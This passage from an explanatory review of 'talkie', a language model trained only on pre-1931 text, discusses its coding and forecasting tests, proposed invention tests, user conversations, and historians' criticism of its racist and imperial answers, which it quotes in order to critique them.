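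The rewriting had a larger effect. Both modern models lost accuracy, while the two smaller vintage models gained about 4 points each. talkie's further rise of 1.1 points was not statistically significant. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2.

If the rewriting had only made the questions harder, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 should have lost accuracy too. The style of a test therefore considerably affects a model's score. For talkie, the benefit of a more familiar style may have offset some added difficulty. Alternatively, prose meant to sound older than 1800 may also be somewhat unfamiliar to a model that learned mostly from later writing. Claude's imitation of old prose may also differ from real old prose.

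This result is also relevant to the knowledge gap between talkie and its twin. Levine and colleagues removed questions with anachronistic content, but the ones they kept were presumably still in modern English, so unfamiliar wording could account for some of the remaining gap. Giving both models the same questions in modern and older English would show how much.

### Learning Python from a few examples

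The team also tested the ability to write Python programs, which no text from before 1931 could have covered. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

Each problem gives the first line of a function, which is a small reusable program, and describes what the function should do. In one problem, the function must add 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the rest of the function, and a computer runs it through an average of 7.7 checks per problem. The answer counts as correct only if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand, because many published programming exercises already had solutions online.

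talkie had no reason to know what a Python function looks like, so the team put several complete ones, chosen at random, in the prompt before the problem. Researchers call these in-context examples. They do not change the model's parameters. The model has to work out from a page or so of text that the word "return" comes before the result, for example, and that square brackets enclose a list.

The team measured success with pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 tries. Running exactly 100 tries gives a rather erratic result, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* tries would include at least one of them:

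pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* selected tries are wrong. With *n* = 200 tries and *k* = 100, a problem the model solved only once counts as half solved, because the one correct answer has an even chance of being selected. Two correct answers raise the score to 75%, and five raise it to 97%. The talkie report does not give *n*.

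pass@100 is therefore a generous measure, suited to detecting the first traces of an ability. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each and 70.2% with 100. Their ordinary GPT models, without special training on code, solved almost none even with 100 tries, though those models had no example functions in the prompt.

Levine and colleagues ran the test on a series of matched pairs of vintage and web-trained models. The vintage models did far worse, but their scores rose slowly and steadily with training compute. The chart's scale ends at 25%, so even the best web-trained model solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. The web-trained models had an advantage because FineWeb, their training data, contains code.

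Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt. Scores may rise with model size because larger models understand the descriptions better, or because they are better at copying and altering the examples in the prompt. The team could test this by grouping problems by how closely the nearest example resembles a solution, then scoring each group separately. The team doesn't say in the report where the examples came from, and a random selection of short Python functions may well include one that nearly solves the problem.

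Later experiments by the Hugging Face user ricdomolm suggest that the gap in programming mostly reflects the text the models were first trained on. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm describes training talkie's base model on 100,000 records of an AI agent repairing software. Over five runs, the resulting model solved an average of 4.48% of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real faults in Python projects. *talkie-web-coder* reports that the web-trained model, given the same kind of training, solved 5.75% over three runs.

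That is an average of 20 tasks for talkie and about 26 for the twin. The number varied between runs, from 16 to 23 for talkie and from 23 to 31 for the twin, so the difference could be partly chance. Both scores are also low, and the tasks these models can solve may need little knowledge. Even so, after the same training in programming, the model trained on old text was not far behind the one trained on the web. The experiment cannot show what talkie could do with Python from old text alone, because the 100,000 records contain so much Python.

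### The cipher: a plus sign becomes a minus

The most interesting success in the HumanEval test involved a simple cipher. The problem gives the model a function, encode_shift, that replaces each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet, wrapping around from "z" to "a". The model has to write decode_shift, which recovers the original text.

If "a" is 0 and "z" is 25, encoding works as follows:

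new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

"Mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The letters of "oz" have positions 14 and 25. Adding 5 gives 19 and 30, and since 30 leaves a remainder of 4, the encoded word is "te".

talkie copied the line that does this and changed one character, so that the program subtracts 5 instead of adding it. For "te", this gives 14 and −1. In Python, −1 mod 26 is 25, so the program correctly returns "oz". In some other languages, including C, the same operation gives −1, and the "z" would have come out wrong. Nothing in talkie's training could have told it which convention Python follows, so it was fortunate that the simplest change was enough.

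Levine and colleagues write that this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". An inverse function undoes what another function does, as decoding undoes encoding. talkie could have learned the idea from its training text, because encyclopedias described ciphers long before 1931 and schoolbooks taught that subtraction reverses addition. Connecting the English word "decode" with a minus sign in an unknown programming language would be an impressive generalisation.

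But talkie might also have made the right change by accident. A model with a long line of unfamiliar symbols in its prompt is likely to copy the line and occasionally make a mistake. An exact copy would fail, because it would shift the letters another five places forward. A minus sign is a plausible mistake, since one already appears a few characters later in the same line. With 100 tries, the mistake doesn't have to be common:

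| Chance of the right change in one try | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 3% | 95% |

Talkie could also have stumbled on a correct answer in more than one way. Changing the 5 to 21 would work too, because moving 21 places forward in a 26-letter alphabet is the same as moving 5 back. The full test gave each model 164 problems, and the team chose this answer as an example because it was striking. The report doesn't state how many of talkie's tries at the cipher succeeded. If half did, an accident would be very unlikely, but one or two successes would prove little.

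A control experiment could settle the matter more directly by keeping the example functions and encode_shift unchanged, but changing the name and description of the unfinished function to ask for a second encoder. Researchers would compare the probability of a minus sign, at the point where a decoder needs one, under the two requests. If it were 30% when the prompt asked for a decoder and 1% when it asked for another encoder, talkie would be responding to the meaning of the request. If it were 1% both times, the success was probably a copying error. Anyone who runs the base model can read these probabilities directly, without repeated tries.

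The control should also work in reverse. If the encoder in the prompt subtracts 5, the decoder should add 5, and a model that merely tends to write minus signs would get this wrong. Replacing "encode" and "decode" with invented words would test whether talkie relies on the familiar words or can infer the relation from the rest of the prompt.

Even a clear result would cover only addition and subtraction. HumanEval contains a harder problem of the same type, decode_cyclic, which could test whether the ability extends further. Its encoder splits a text into groups of three letters and moves the first letter of each group to the end, so "wizard" becomes "izwrda". The decoder can move the last letter of each group back to the front, which requires several coordinated changes to the code. A shorter solution is to run the encoder twice more, since three moves restore each group.

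A single slip while copying the encoder would be very unlikely to produce either solution. Failure would be weaker evidence than success, because the problem is hard even for a model trained on code. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved it in about one try in 200.

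## Can it anticipate later events and inventions?

The Python tests measured what talkie could learn from a few examples in its prompt. Levine and colleagues also wanted to know how well a model can anticipate later developments from old text alone. They have published an early test using historical events and propose others using inventions.

### Surprisingness in bits per byte

The test uses the same penalty for each token, in bits, as talkie's training. For a passage that takes up *B* bytes, the surprisingness is the sum of these penalties divided by *B*:

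surprisingness = −(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ p(token *t* | all the tokens before *t*)

A byte stores one English letter, space or punctuation mark. Dividing by the number of bytes allows a fair comparison between short and long passages, and between models that split text into different tokens.

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 event descriptions from "On This Day", a *New York Times* feature, were to talkie, and averaged the results by decade. The average rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This may be because events became harder to foresee the further they lay from 1930, until talkie's training text was no more help with 1990 than with 1970. Changes in the language of the descriptions could produce the same curve.

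The method draws on Calcifer Computing's work on temporal language models, which deals with changes in language directly. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, describe the first of these models, TLM-1. It is an encoder, like StoriesLM, and it learned two tasks together: predicting the contents of a document and identifying when someone published it. Bayes' rule connects the two tasks. In its simplest form:

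p(word | date) = p(date | word) × p(word) / p(date)

Suppose 1% of a collection dates from 2020, but the model gives 2020 a 4% probability for documents containing "lockdown". This implies that the word was four times as common in 2020 as in the collection as a whole. Dividing by p(date), here 1%, prevents a word from seeming popular in a year merely because the collection has many documents from that year. Duderstadt and Helm use a more elaborate Bayesian framework to separate real changes in language from several sources of anachronism. With it, TLM-1 detected social trends and changes in the meanings of words in contemporary American English. Its internal representations of dates also formed a curve in chronological order.

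talkie has no date labels, so nobody can ask it how probable a sentence would be in 1890 and then in 1925. The "On This Day" test keeps the model fixed and changes the date of the events instead. It therefore has no equivalent of TLM-1's correction for anachronism.

### A second test with 2,344 events

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on several vintage models in June 2026, using all 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. They asked each model what it thought about an event, then gave it a description of the event and a sentence stating the year. They scored only the description and the year, not the question.

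| Base model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

At talkie's average rates, a 100-byte description of an event comes to 113.8 bits if the event happened before the cutoff and 160.5 bits if it happened after. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the difference of 46.7 bits makes the later description about 100 trillion times less probable. The difference per byte is much smaller, with a typical probability of 45% for the earlier events and 33% for the later ones.

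The curves for the vintage models began to rise shortly before their cutoffs, as one would expect, since people often write about events years after they happen. A book about the crash of 1929 was more likely to appear later in the 1930s than in 1930, so talkie's text must contain much less about the crash than about the panic of 1907.

Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, has almost the same ratio as talkie. Its average rose from 0.855 to 1.214, or by a factor of 1.42. This is weak evidence that Llama anticipates events after its cutoff as poorly as talkie does, because only 38 of the 2,344 events came after Llama's cutoff, all within about two years. A few entries about the same war or election could have a large effect on the average for those events. Llama's results by decade, which are based on far more events, were roughly flat and fell slightly towards the present.

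### Why this is not yet a measure of forecasting

A model can predict an event and still assign a very low probability to a description of it. The name "Sputnik" takes up seven of the 68 bytes in the sentence "The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite." Suppose the other 61 bytes were no more surprising to talkie than an average description from before 1931. They would contribute about 69 bits. If talkie split the name into four tokens and gave each a probability of one in a thousand, the name would add another 40 bits. The total would be 109 bits, or 1.61 per byte, which is almost exactly talkie's average for events after the cutoff. The name alone would account for the whole increase over the pre-1931 average, even if the model assigned a high probability to a Soviet satellite launch.

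Modern phrasing has a similar effect. According to *GPT-1905*, Hla's model with a 1905 cutoff averaged 0.787 bits per byte on its validation text, which was kept aside to check the training. GPT-1900, which has the same number of parameters, averaged 1.455 on Wikipedia's descriptions of events before its own cutoff. Some of this gap must be because one-sentence descriptions offer less context than a page from a book, but some is probably due to modern wording. If the wording were equally modern for every event, it would raise the whole curve without changing its shape. However, a computer virus is much harder to describe than a battle of 1815 in words that a reader of 1930 would know.

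The score in the test by Luo and colleagues also depends on how well a model predicts an event's year. A model trained on text about the event may be able to supply the date, while one that assigns equal probability to each of a hundred years needs log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to encode it. Averaged over 100 bytes, that adds 0.066 bits per byte, about a seventh of talkie's increase. The exact year of an event decades away usually can't be forecast, so this part of the score has little to do with foresight.

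The kinds of events that people record also change over time. Lists for the nineteenth century are full of wars, treaties and elections, which talkie's newspapers covered every week. Many of the people and institutions in the news in 1935 had already been in the news in 1925, but the 1950s and 1960s brought space flights, new African states and televised debates. This may explain why the rise was greatest two decades after the cutoff, though the leaked text about Roosevelt and the Second World War could also have held down the scores for the 1930s and 1940s.

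The scores before the cutoff reflect what talkie was trained on, not its ability to forecast. Its training text covered the Boer War, so a description of that war was less surprising. The rise after 1930 therefore mostly reflects the end of that training text, and a small rise does not necessarily indicate foresight. TimeCapsuleLLM has the smallest ratio in the table because it predicts descriptions of the past so badly that it has little advantage to lose.

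Researchers could get closer to forecasting by comparing two outcomes described in the same words, such as "Germany invades Poland" and "Poland invades Germany". The names, length and style would then be identical. The model's probability for the true version would be:

*q* = p(true version) / [p(true version) + p(false version)]

The penalty is −log₂ *q*. If the model assigns both versions equal probability, the penalty is 1 bit. If it assigns the true version three times the probability of the false one, *q* is 75% and the penalty falls to 0.4 bits. If the false version is three times as probable, the penalty is 2 bits. An average below 1 bit over hundreds of pairs would be evidence of foresight, provided that the true versions were not just more common phrases and the training data contained no later text that revealed the answers. Grouping the pairs by decade would show how quickly the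 ability fades, and testing models of several sizes would show whether it improves with scale. Levine and colleagues hope to measure both. The predictions talkie makes in conversation can't be scored this way because they come without probabilities.

### Hassabis's question about relativity

Predicting an event requires judging what people will do, but anticipating an invention requires finding an idea that works. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether a system with a 1911 cutoff could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Luo and colleagues trace the proposed test to a 2025 article about Hassabis in *Time*.

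The talkie report mentions that vintage models might make this possible, and Willison correctly lists it among the project's research objectives. Some of the news coverage was less clear. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a report in *Nature*, describes talkie alongside attempts to rediscover later science and concludes that AI is still far from a breakthrough like Einstein's. The talkie report contains no such attempt.

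The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun would bend starlight. A complete collection of physics up to 1911 would include the main physical insight of general relativity. The model would still have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein four more years and the help of a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann.

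Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that the insight is exactly what language models cannot produce. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

- Deduction works out the consequences of a rule.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases.
- Abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling.

Einstein had too few observations to reach his starting assumptions by induction, and he could not deduce them because they were the premises he reasoned from. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model might do the deduction if someone gave it those premises, but considers it "structurally incapable" of coming up with them. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems models of the physical world that combine several kinds of sensory information.

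The scarcity of data is a good argument against explaining general relativity as simple induction, but a weaker argument that language models can't form new hypotheses, because their training text contains many examples of people doing so. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. The result makes it hard to defend a general claim that AI can only rearrange existing ideas, but it doesn't settle Zahavy's point about physics, where the premises have to fit the world as well as each other.

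### What GPT-1900 did with physics

Hla had already tried something like Hassabis's test on GPT-1900, hoping that the model would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity.

One of the puzzles that Hla set was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were only a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact brighter light releases more electrons, and the energy of each depends on the light's frequency, which we see as colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by treating light as separate packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency *f*:

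maximum energy of an electron = *hf* − *W*

Here *h* is Planck's constant and *W* is the energy needed to escape from the metal. If *hf* is less than *W*, no electron escapes however bright the light is.

张 reports that GPT-1900 once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to the idea of packets, but it does not connect their energy with frequency, so it can't explain why dim blue light releases electrons from some metals when bright red light does not. Most of the model's other answers failed, and it tended to imitate the language of old physics without following the relations between the phenomena.

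Hla also trained the model to do better on such problems. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* covers the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and blackbody radiation, the light that hot objects give off. The training method, REINFORCE, assigns a reward to each answer the model writes and makes the tokens in high-reward answers more probable. The training also used a running average of the answers' coherence. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one, v11, did best.

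The score helps to rank versions of the model, but it is weak evidence of discovery. Hla took the 0.58 from step 385 of training, where the evaluation score peaked. The highest of many scores tends to overstate a model's ability because it is partly due to luck. Testing the model on new problems would give a fairer estimate.

A model can also learn the answer from its rewards. If a judge rewards explanations for their similarity to modern physics, each right-or-wrong verdict can convey up to one bit of information, so 385 training steps with one verdict each could convey up to 385 bits. At GPT-1900's average of 2.04 bits per byte for later events, that is enough to specify about 190 bytes of text, which is longer than a sentence stating that light comes in packets whose energy depends on its frequency. Training is far less efficient in practice, but it also normally uses many answers per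 step. A convincing test would reward the model's reasoning on some problems and then examine it on unrelated ones.

A similar objection applies to hints in the prompt. Hla gave GPT-1900 Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a person in a closed box can't tell whether the floor is pressing upwards because of gravity or because the box is accelerating. According to Zahavy, the leap is choosing to treat the two as equivalent, and much of what follows is deduction. GPT-1900 mostly failed even with this help. Its failure is weak evidence about whether language models can make the leap, because GPT-1900 does only slightly better than guessing at everyday reasoning and would probably fail at the deduction too.

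The few promising answers are also open to doubt because the 0.58 version appears to have started from the standard base model, whose training data includes some later text. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stricter alternative, which was trained for five passes on filtered physics texts, then to answer questions, and then to reason about discoveries. Running the same problems on both would help show how much the later text contributed. Hla could also compare them with GPT-1905, which was trained on Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not Einstein's papers of 1905. If GPT-1905 came closer to the idea of the photon, the extra five years of physics might be the reason, but it also had almost twice as much training text.

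### A fair test of invention

Sikorsky's helicopter, Turing's paper and Carlson's xerography all built on earlier work, so a researcher testing talkie on any of them would first have to find out what was already known by the end of 1930.

| Invention | Known before 1931 | What talkie would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sikorsky's helicopter | short helicopter flights and experiments with tail rotors | a controllable design with one main rotor and a tail rotor to stop the body spinning |
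| Turing's paper | the question of whether a mechanical procedure can decide every statement of formal logic | an exact definition of such a procedure and a proof that none can do this |
| Carlson's xerography | materials that conduct electricity better in light, and powder that clings to charged surfaces | a way to combine them to copy a page |

The helicopter is the weakest of the three examples, since talkie could produce the general idea from its training text. Sikorsky also applied for the patent in 1931, only months after the cutoff, although it did not appear until 1935. The best-known statement of Turing's question is in a 1928 German textbook by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, which a mainly English corpus may not include, so the prompt would have to explain the question.

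It is hard to explain a problem without giving away the solution when you already know it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns well-known discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model has to reconstruct the method. A modern model might still recognise the puzzle, much as models identified companies whose names Sarkar and Vafa had removed. For talkie, the main benefit would be keeping modern terms out of the prompt. It would be safer still to take the problem statement from a document of the time, such as an office manager's complaint about copying letters by hand.

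The researcher could then add hints in a fixed order and record when talkie succeeds. For xerography, the opening prompt would ask only for a quick way to copy a printed page. The first hint would be that selenium conducts electricity better in light, and the second that powder clings to a charged surface. It would be remarkable if talkie succeeded with the opening prompt alone. If it needed both hints, its success would still show that it could combine two facts, but not that it could work out which facts mattered, as Carlson had to.

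Surprisingness can help here too, if the researcher compares descriptions that use the same words in a different order. In Carlson's process, one charges a plate in the dark and then exposes it to an image of the page. The light drains the charge from the bright areas, and powder sticks to the rest. If one exposes the plate first and charges it afterwards, the charge spreads evenly and no image forms. Comparing the surprisingness of the two orders to talkie would be a more sensitive measure than asking it to invent the process, and would show whether the model had grasped why the process works.

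This matters because a correct prediction does not require a correct theory. In an experiment that 张 describes, Mullainathan and colleagues trained an AI model on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. A discovery test should therefore require talkie to apply its own proposal to a new case. If it suggests a tail rotor, for example, it should be able to predict what would happen if the main rotor turned the other way.

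Graders should read the answers mixed with failed proposals by inventors of the period, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They should also accept solutions that differ from the historical one. In 1936, for example, Alonzo Church and Turing both correctly answered the same question using very different definitions of a procedure. Turing's problem is the easiest to grade because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas checking a helicopter proposal takes an engineer or a simulation.

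Three famous successes are also too few to judge by, and people chose them with hindsight. A better test would use patents drawn at random from the 1930s, with the number of attempts at each fixed in advance. The modern twin could serve as a control, but it would need problems that inventors solved only after its web text ends, since it may have read about the 1930s inventions. Those problems should be about as difficult as talkie's and as far beyond the model's cutoff. If both models failed equally often, the likely cause would be the limits of a 13-billion-parameter model, whereas talkie's old text would be the more likely cause if only talkie failed.

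## What talkie says, and how users and historians responded

Most people who tried talkie in the spring of 2026 typed a question into the chat page on the project's website and shared the answer if it was funny or shocking. Few ran controlled tests. On the live feed, Claude Sonnet supplied the questions and commented on the replies, sometimes incorrectly. In one comment, it criticized talkie for ignoring the first flight from England to Australia, but linked that flight to Alcock and Brown, who had flown across the Atlantic.

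These conversations are weak evidence of what people thought in 1930. An answer may reflect opinion at the time, but it may also come from much older books or from talkie's chat training, or have no basis. Each answer is also only one of many possible answers, because talkie chooses each token partly at random.

### Steamships in 2026

talkie's answer about the world of 2026 drew the most attention. The Decoder reports that it described a Europe of a billion people, with cheap books and a network of iron railroads. Steamships would take ten days from London to New York, and "winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London."

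This would have been a strange forecast in 1930. Railways had covered Europe for decades, and in 1929 the German liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in less than five days. A ten-day crossing would have impressed a reader in the 1840s. The answer probably reflects the older books in talkie's corpus more than opinion at the cutoff.

Other users' conversations fit this explanation. Two users asked about the future without specifying which year talkie should answer from. One asked about talking to someone a hundred years in the future, and talkie wrote as if the year were 1846 and predicted that trains would reach sixty miles an hour by 1950. The other asked about 2025 and got a more up-to-date forecast, with a four-day Atlantic crossing and power from sunlight and waterfalls once the coal ran out.

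A researcher could check this with the base model by giving it the unfinished sentence "The fastest steamers now cross the Atlantic in", first on its own and then under a newspaper heading dated December 1930, and comparing the probabilities of "five" and "ten" as the next word. If the heading made "five" much more likely, talkie would have learned the later figure, and the users' questions would have failed to bring it out.

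### War, talking pictures and the end of the sun

talkie came closer to the mood of 1930 when someone asked about a second world war. It thought one unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder, but warned of "smouldering animosities" and named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible opponents. The leading powers had signed a pact renouncing war in 1928, and Italy and Yugoslavia had quarrelled over the Adriatic coast for much of the decade. Japan invaded Manchuria nine months after talkie's cutoff, so part of the answer even looks like foresight.

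But Landymore describes another user's conversation in which talkie predicted a world war in 1936. Anyone who collects enough answers can find one that matches what happened. Asking the same question 200 times and counting the predictions of war would be more informative. If talkie predicted war in 30% of its answers, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, which is small enough to compare talkie with another model. The text about the Second World War that got past the filter could still have influenced the result.

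When the team tested talkie on talking pictures, the films it is named after, it called them "overrated" and wrote that they would "never replace silent films". A newspaper critic could easily have written this in 1928, but by the end of 1930 Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films. Only the last year or two of talkie's training text could have described this change, and far more of the text dates from when sound films were an experiment or did not exist.

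Landymore also reports talkie's prediction that the sun would stop shining by 1999, and suggests that it may reflect contemporary anxiety about the new millennium. This seems unlikely, since few people in 1930 were worrying about 1999. Even pessimistic nineteenth-century physicists expected the sun to last for millions of years. The image of a darkened sun might have come from sermons on biblical prophecy, but talkie seems to have invented the date.

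### A pelican and a gentleman from Virginia

Willison often tests new models by asking for an SVG, a modern image format, of a pelican riding a bicycle. talkie responded as if the request were a question about history. According to Willison, its reply was that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and that pelicans are sometimes seen "fishing on horseback, on the banks of the Rhine".

talkie's training text predates the term "SVG", so the model invented a plausible-sounding reference-book entry that doesn't reflect any belief from the past. Its chat training on confidently written reference books probably encouraged this.

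The same tendency affects what talkie says about itself. In the forum post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, it describes itself as an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856, who went to Princeton, studied law and published several books. The birth year, state, university, legal studies and books match Woodrow Wilson, the US president during the First World War. But Wilson married twice and briefly practised law, which the man talkie describes did not. talkie may have combined parts of Wilson's biography with details common in entries about other men. The character isn't fixed, since talkie gave other users different occupations, but a model is likely to describe itself as an educated white American man when most of the biographies in its corpus are about such men.

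Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* likewise compares the chat version to "an educated gentleman of the high imperial era" who is very well read and "full of bad ideas".

### Why programmers and writers welcomed it

Willison was pleased that someone had made a capable model from out-of-copyright text. He hoped the team would also publish the base model's training text, since nobody owns it.

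The novelist Robin Sloan was more interested in discovery. Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, calls the project "a triumph" and writes that earlier vintage models had mostly been gimmicks. He proposes an easier test than Hassabis's question about general relativity, which is whether a vintage model can work out, without being told, that electric circuits correspond to George Boole's algebra of true and false statements. Claude Shannon showed this in the late 1930s as a student at MIT, and his finding became a foundation of digital computing. A vintage model that made the same connection would be some evidence that modern models could make similar ones today.

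When Sloan asked talkie whether there was any correspondence between circuits and Boole's logic, talkie's reply was "I think not", with the explanation that logic was independent of electricity. Most people in 1930 would probably have agreed. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had suggested the connection in an 1886 letter, but it remained unpublished for decades, so talkie's training text is unlikely to have included it. Sloan accepts that the question was not a fair test, because talkie was not trained to work through a problem at length. He also points out that Shannon worked with real, tangled circuits and had more than language to draw on.

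Another user described relays that switch each other on and off, mentioned Boole and asked whether such relays could perform fast calculations. This time talkie agreed that they could in theory, but said the machine would be useless because nobody would be found to work it. The user had already supplied the connection Shannon made between relays and Boole's logic. Agreeing with a suggestion is much weaker evidence of insight than making it, and talkie might have agreed even if the suggestion had been wrong.

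On 1 May, Duvenaud discussed talkie on the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. The episode description, The New York Times' *OpenAI’s Big Reset + A.I. in the Doctor’s Office + Talkie, a pre-1930s LLM* (2026), includes the question of whether a model trained only on very old texts can predict the future. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack quote Duvenaud as saying that the team wanted everything to be publicly available and chose a cutoff with "almost zero legal headaches".

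They also criticise the team for assuming that if an old model can predict its future, modern models can predict ours. Researchers can check a vintage model's forecasts decades ahead without waiting decades, which they can't do with a modern model. But the inference is uncertain, because success in predicting the 1940s would carry over only if the same kinds of evidence were as useful for predicting the 2040s.

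### Racist and imperial answers

Polay and colleagues published their article in July 2026 on Active History, a website where historians write for the public. The article reproduces talkie's answer when asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. talkie answered that it would not, because the association would harm the child, and that Black and white people should be kept separate. Another answer described women as intellectually inferior to men.

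Many people held these views in 1930, and state laws in the southern US required segregated schools. But others had opposed such views in print for years. W. E. B. Du Bois had edited *The Crisis*, the magazine of a Black civil rights organisation, since 1910, and the psychologist Leta Hollingworth had published research disputing claims that women were mentally inferior. Polay and colleagues object that a casual user cannot tell that talkie's answer represents one side of an argument.

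talkie's answers about India show how much its output can depend on which training texts a question draws on. One user asked whether India would ever be free. talkie named George V as emperor and replied that British rule was certain to continue and that most Indians were perfectly contented with it. The answer did not mention the Indian National Congress, which had demanded complete independence in December 1929, or Gandhi's march against the salt tax, which newspapers around the world covered in 1930.

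Another user asked how likely Indian independence was, and talkie answered that it was bound to come. That answer seems to draw on older writing, because it described annual congresses that had met for the past dozen years, which points to the late 1890s, and a demand that the queen become empress of India, a title she had received in 1876. The older material was therefore more favourable to independence, so talkie's prejudices don't simply reflect the age of its sources.

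Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had run into a similar problem when their experts could not agree on how ethnocentric a plausible answer from 1914 should be. A bigoted answer from talkie may sound authentic because modern readers expect it of the period, but sounding authentic doesn't show how common the view was or who held it.

### Whose voices are in the corpus?

Polay and colleagues argue that the problem begins with the training text, which is "likely dominated by white, male, and elite writers". They cannot check this directly because talkie's team has not published the corpus. But most people in 1930 left no published writing in English. Most people in British India, for example, could not read, and those who wrote usually did so in other languages. Newspapers and court decisions mention many people who never published anything, but usually in the words of a reporter or judge.

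Digitisation narrows the record further. As Polay and colleagues explain, much was never printed, much of what was printed is not online, and most scanned handwriting has no transcription. Historians have worked around these gaps, for instance by using colonial ledgers to map the lives of enslaved people and oral traditions to reconstruct Indigenous histories. A model trained to predict printed text does nothing comparable, because training scores it only on how well it predicts the words in that text.

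The settings used to generate answers can make the imbalance worse. Exchanges on the live feed displayed a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program raises every probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. If the training text leads talkie to give "No" a probability of 80% and "Yes" 20% at the start of an answer, the odds in favour of "No" rise from 4 to 4^(1/0.7), or about 7.2, and "Yes" appears only 12% of the time. A view with a 10% share would fall to about 4%.

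Researchers could use the base model to test whether the corpus lacks other voices or just contains fewer of them. They could prompt the model with the name of the *Chicago Defender*, a leading Black newspaper, and a headline about school segregation. If the continuation contained arguments like those in the *Defender*, talkie would have learned its writers' views, and the chat version would just not be expressing them. If it repeated the arguments of white newspapers, the corpus probably contains too little of the *Defender* or papers like it.

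The team's main response to criticism that talkie's sources are too narrow is its plan to add other languages, which Levine and colleagues call "a high priority", partly because it would increase the diversity of perspectives. French and German books would add writers from other countries, but many would still be wealthy men. Newspapers in Bengali or Yiddish would change the mix more, if good transcriptions existed. The plan doesn't address handwritten sources or people who left no written record.

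Polay and colleagues are less convincing when they fault the team for not building a representative corpus, because they also write that the sources needed for anything close to the full archive do not exist in machine-readable form. The team could not have used those sources in 2026, but it could have published a breakdown of the corpus by place, decade and type of publication, and warned users about the largest gaps.

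### Did the team ignore historians?

The article's most specific complaint comes from Farr, a computer science doctoral student who studies historical document transcription. Five months before the release, Levine and Radford spoke with her for an hour. Farr had expected to discuss new transcription tools, but according to the article, they asked her how to find training data for a forecasting model. When she asked what they would include and how they would acknowledge the gaps, they showed only "vague interest" and considered the matter outside their current scope.

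The release report thanks Farr for "helpful discussions". It also thanks the historians Benjamin Breen, Mackenzie Cooley and Mark Humphries, along with Greg Leppert, who leads the Harvard initiative that supplied many of the books. The team therefore consulted people with relevant knowledge, but their advice may not have affected the model, since one of those thanked says that hers did not. Levine has a Cambridge master's degree in the history, philosophy and sociology of science, so ignorance of the problem is an unlikely explanation.

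Farr's article is the only published account of the meeting, and the team does not appear to have replied to it. The report invites researchers and institutions to collaborate, and Polay and colleagues acknowledge that the team says it will work with historians on later models. They want historians and archivists to help design those models instead of testing them afterwards. A historian who joined before training could still change which documents went into the corpus.

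### A warning or a filter

The team addressed offensive answers in advance, warning in its report that talkie "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on" and can offend users. This wording is more careful than the project's tagline, "an LM from 1930", because it attributes the views to particular texts rather than to a whole year.

After the release, the team added a second model, from the Qwen3Guard family, to check questions and answers on the chat page. It covers any answer it flags as inappropriate with a notice and a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues find this inadequate because the notice doesn't mention history. They would prefer a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow view of the past.

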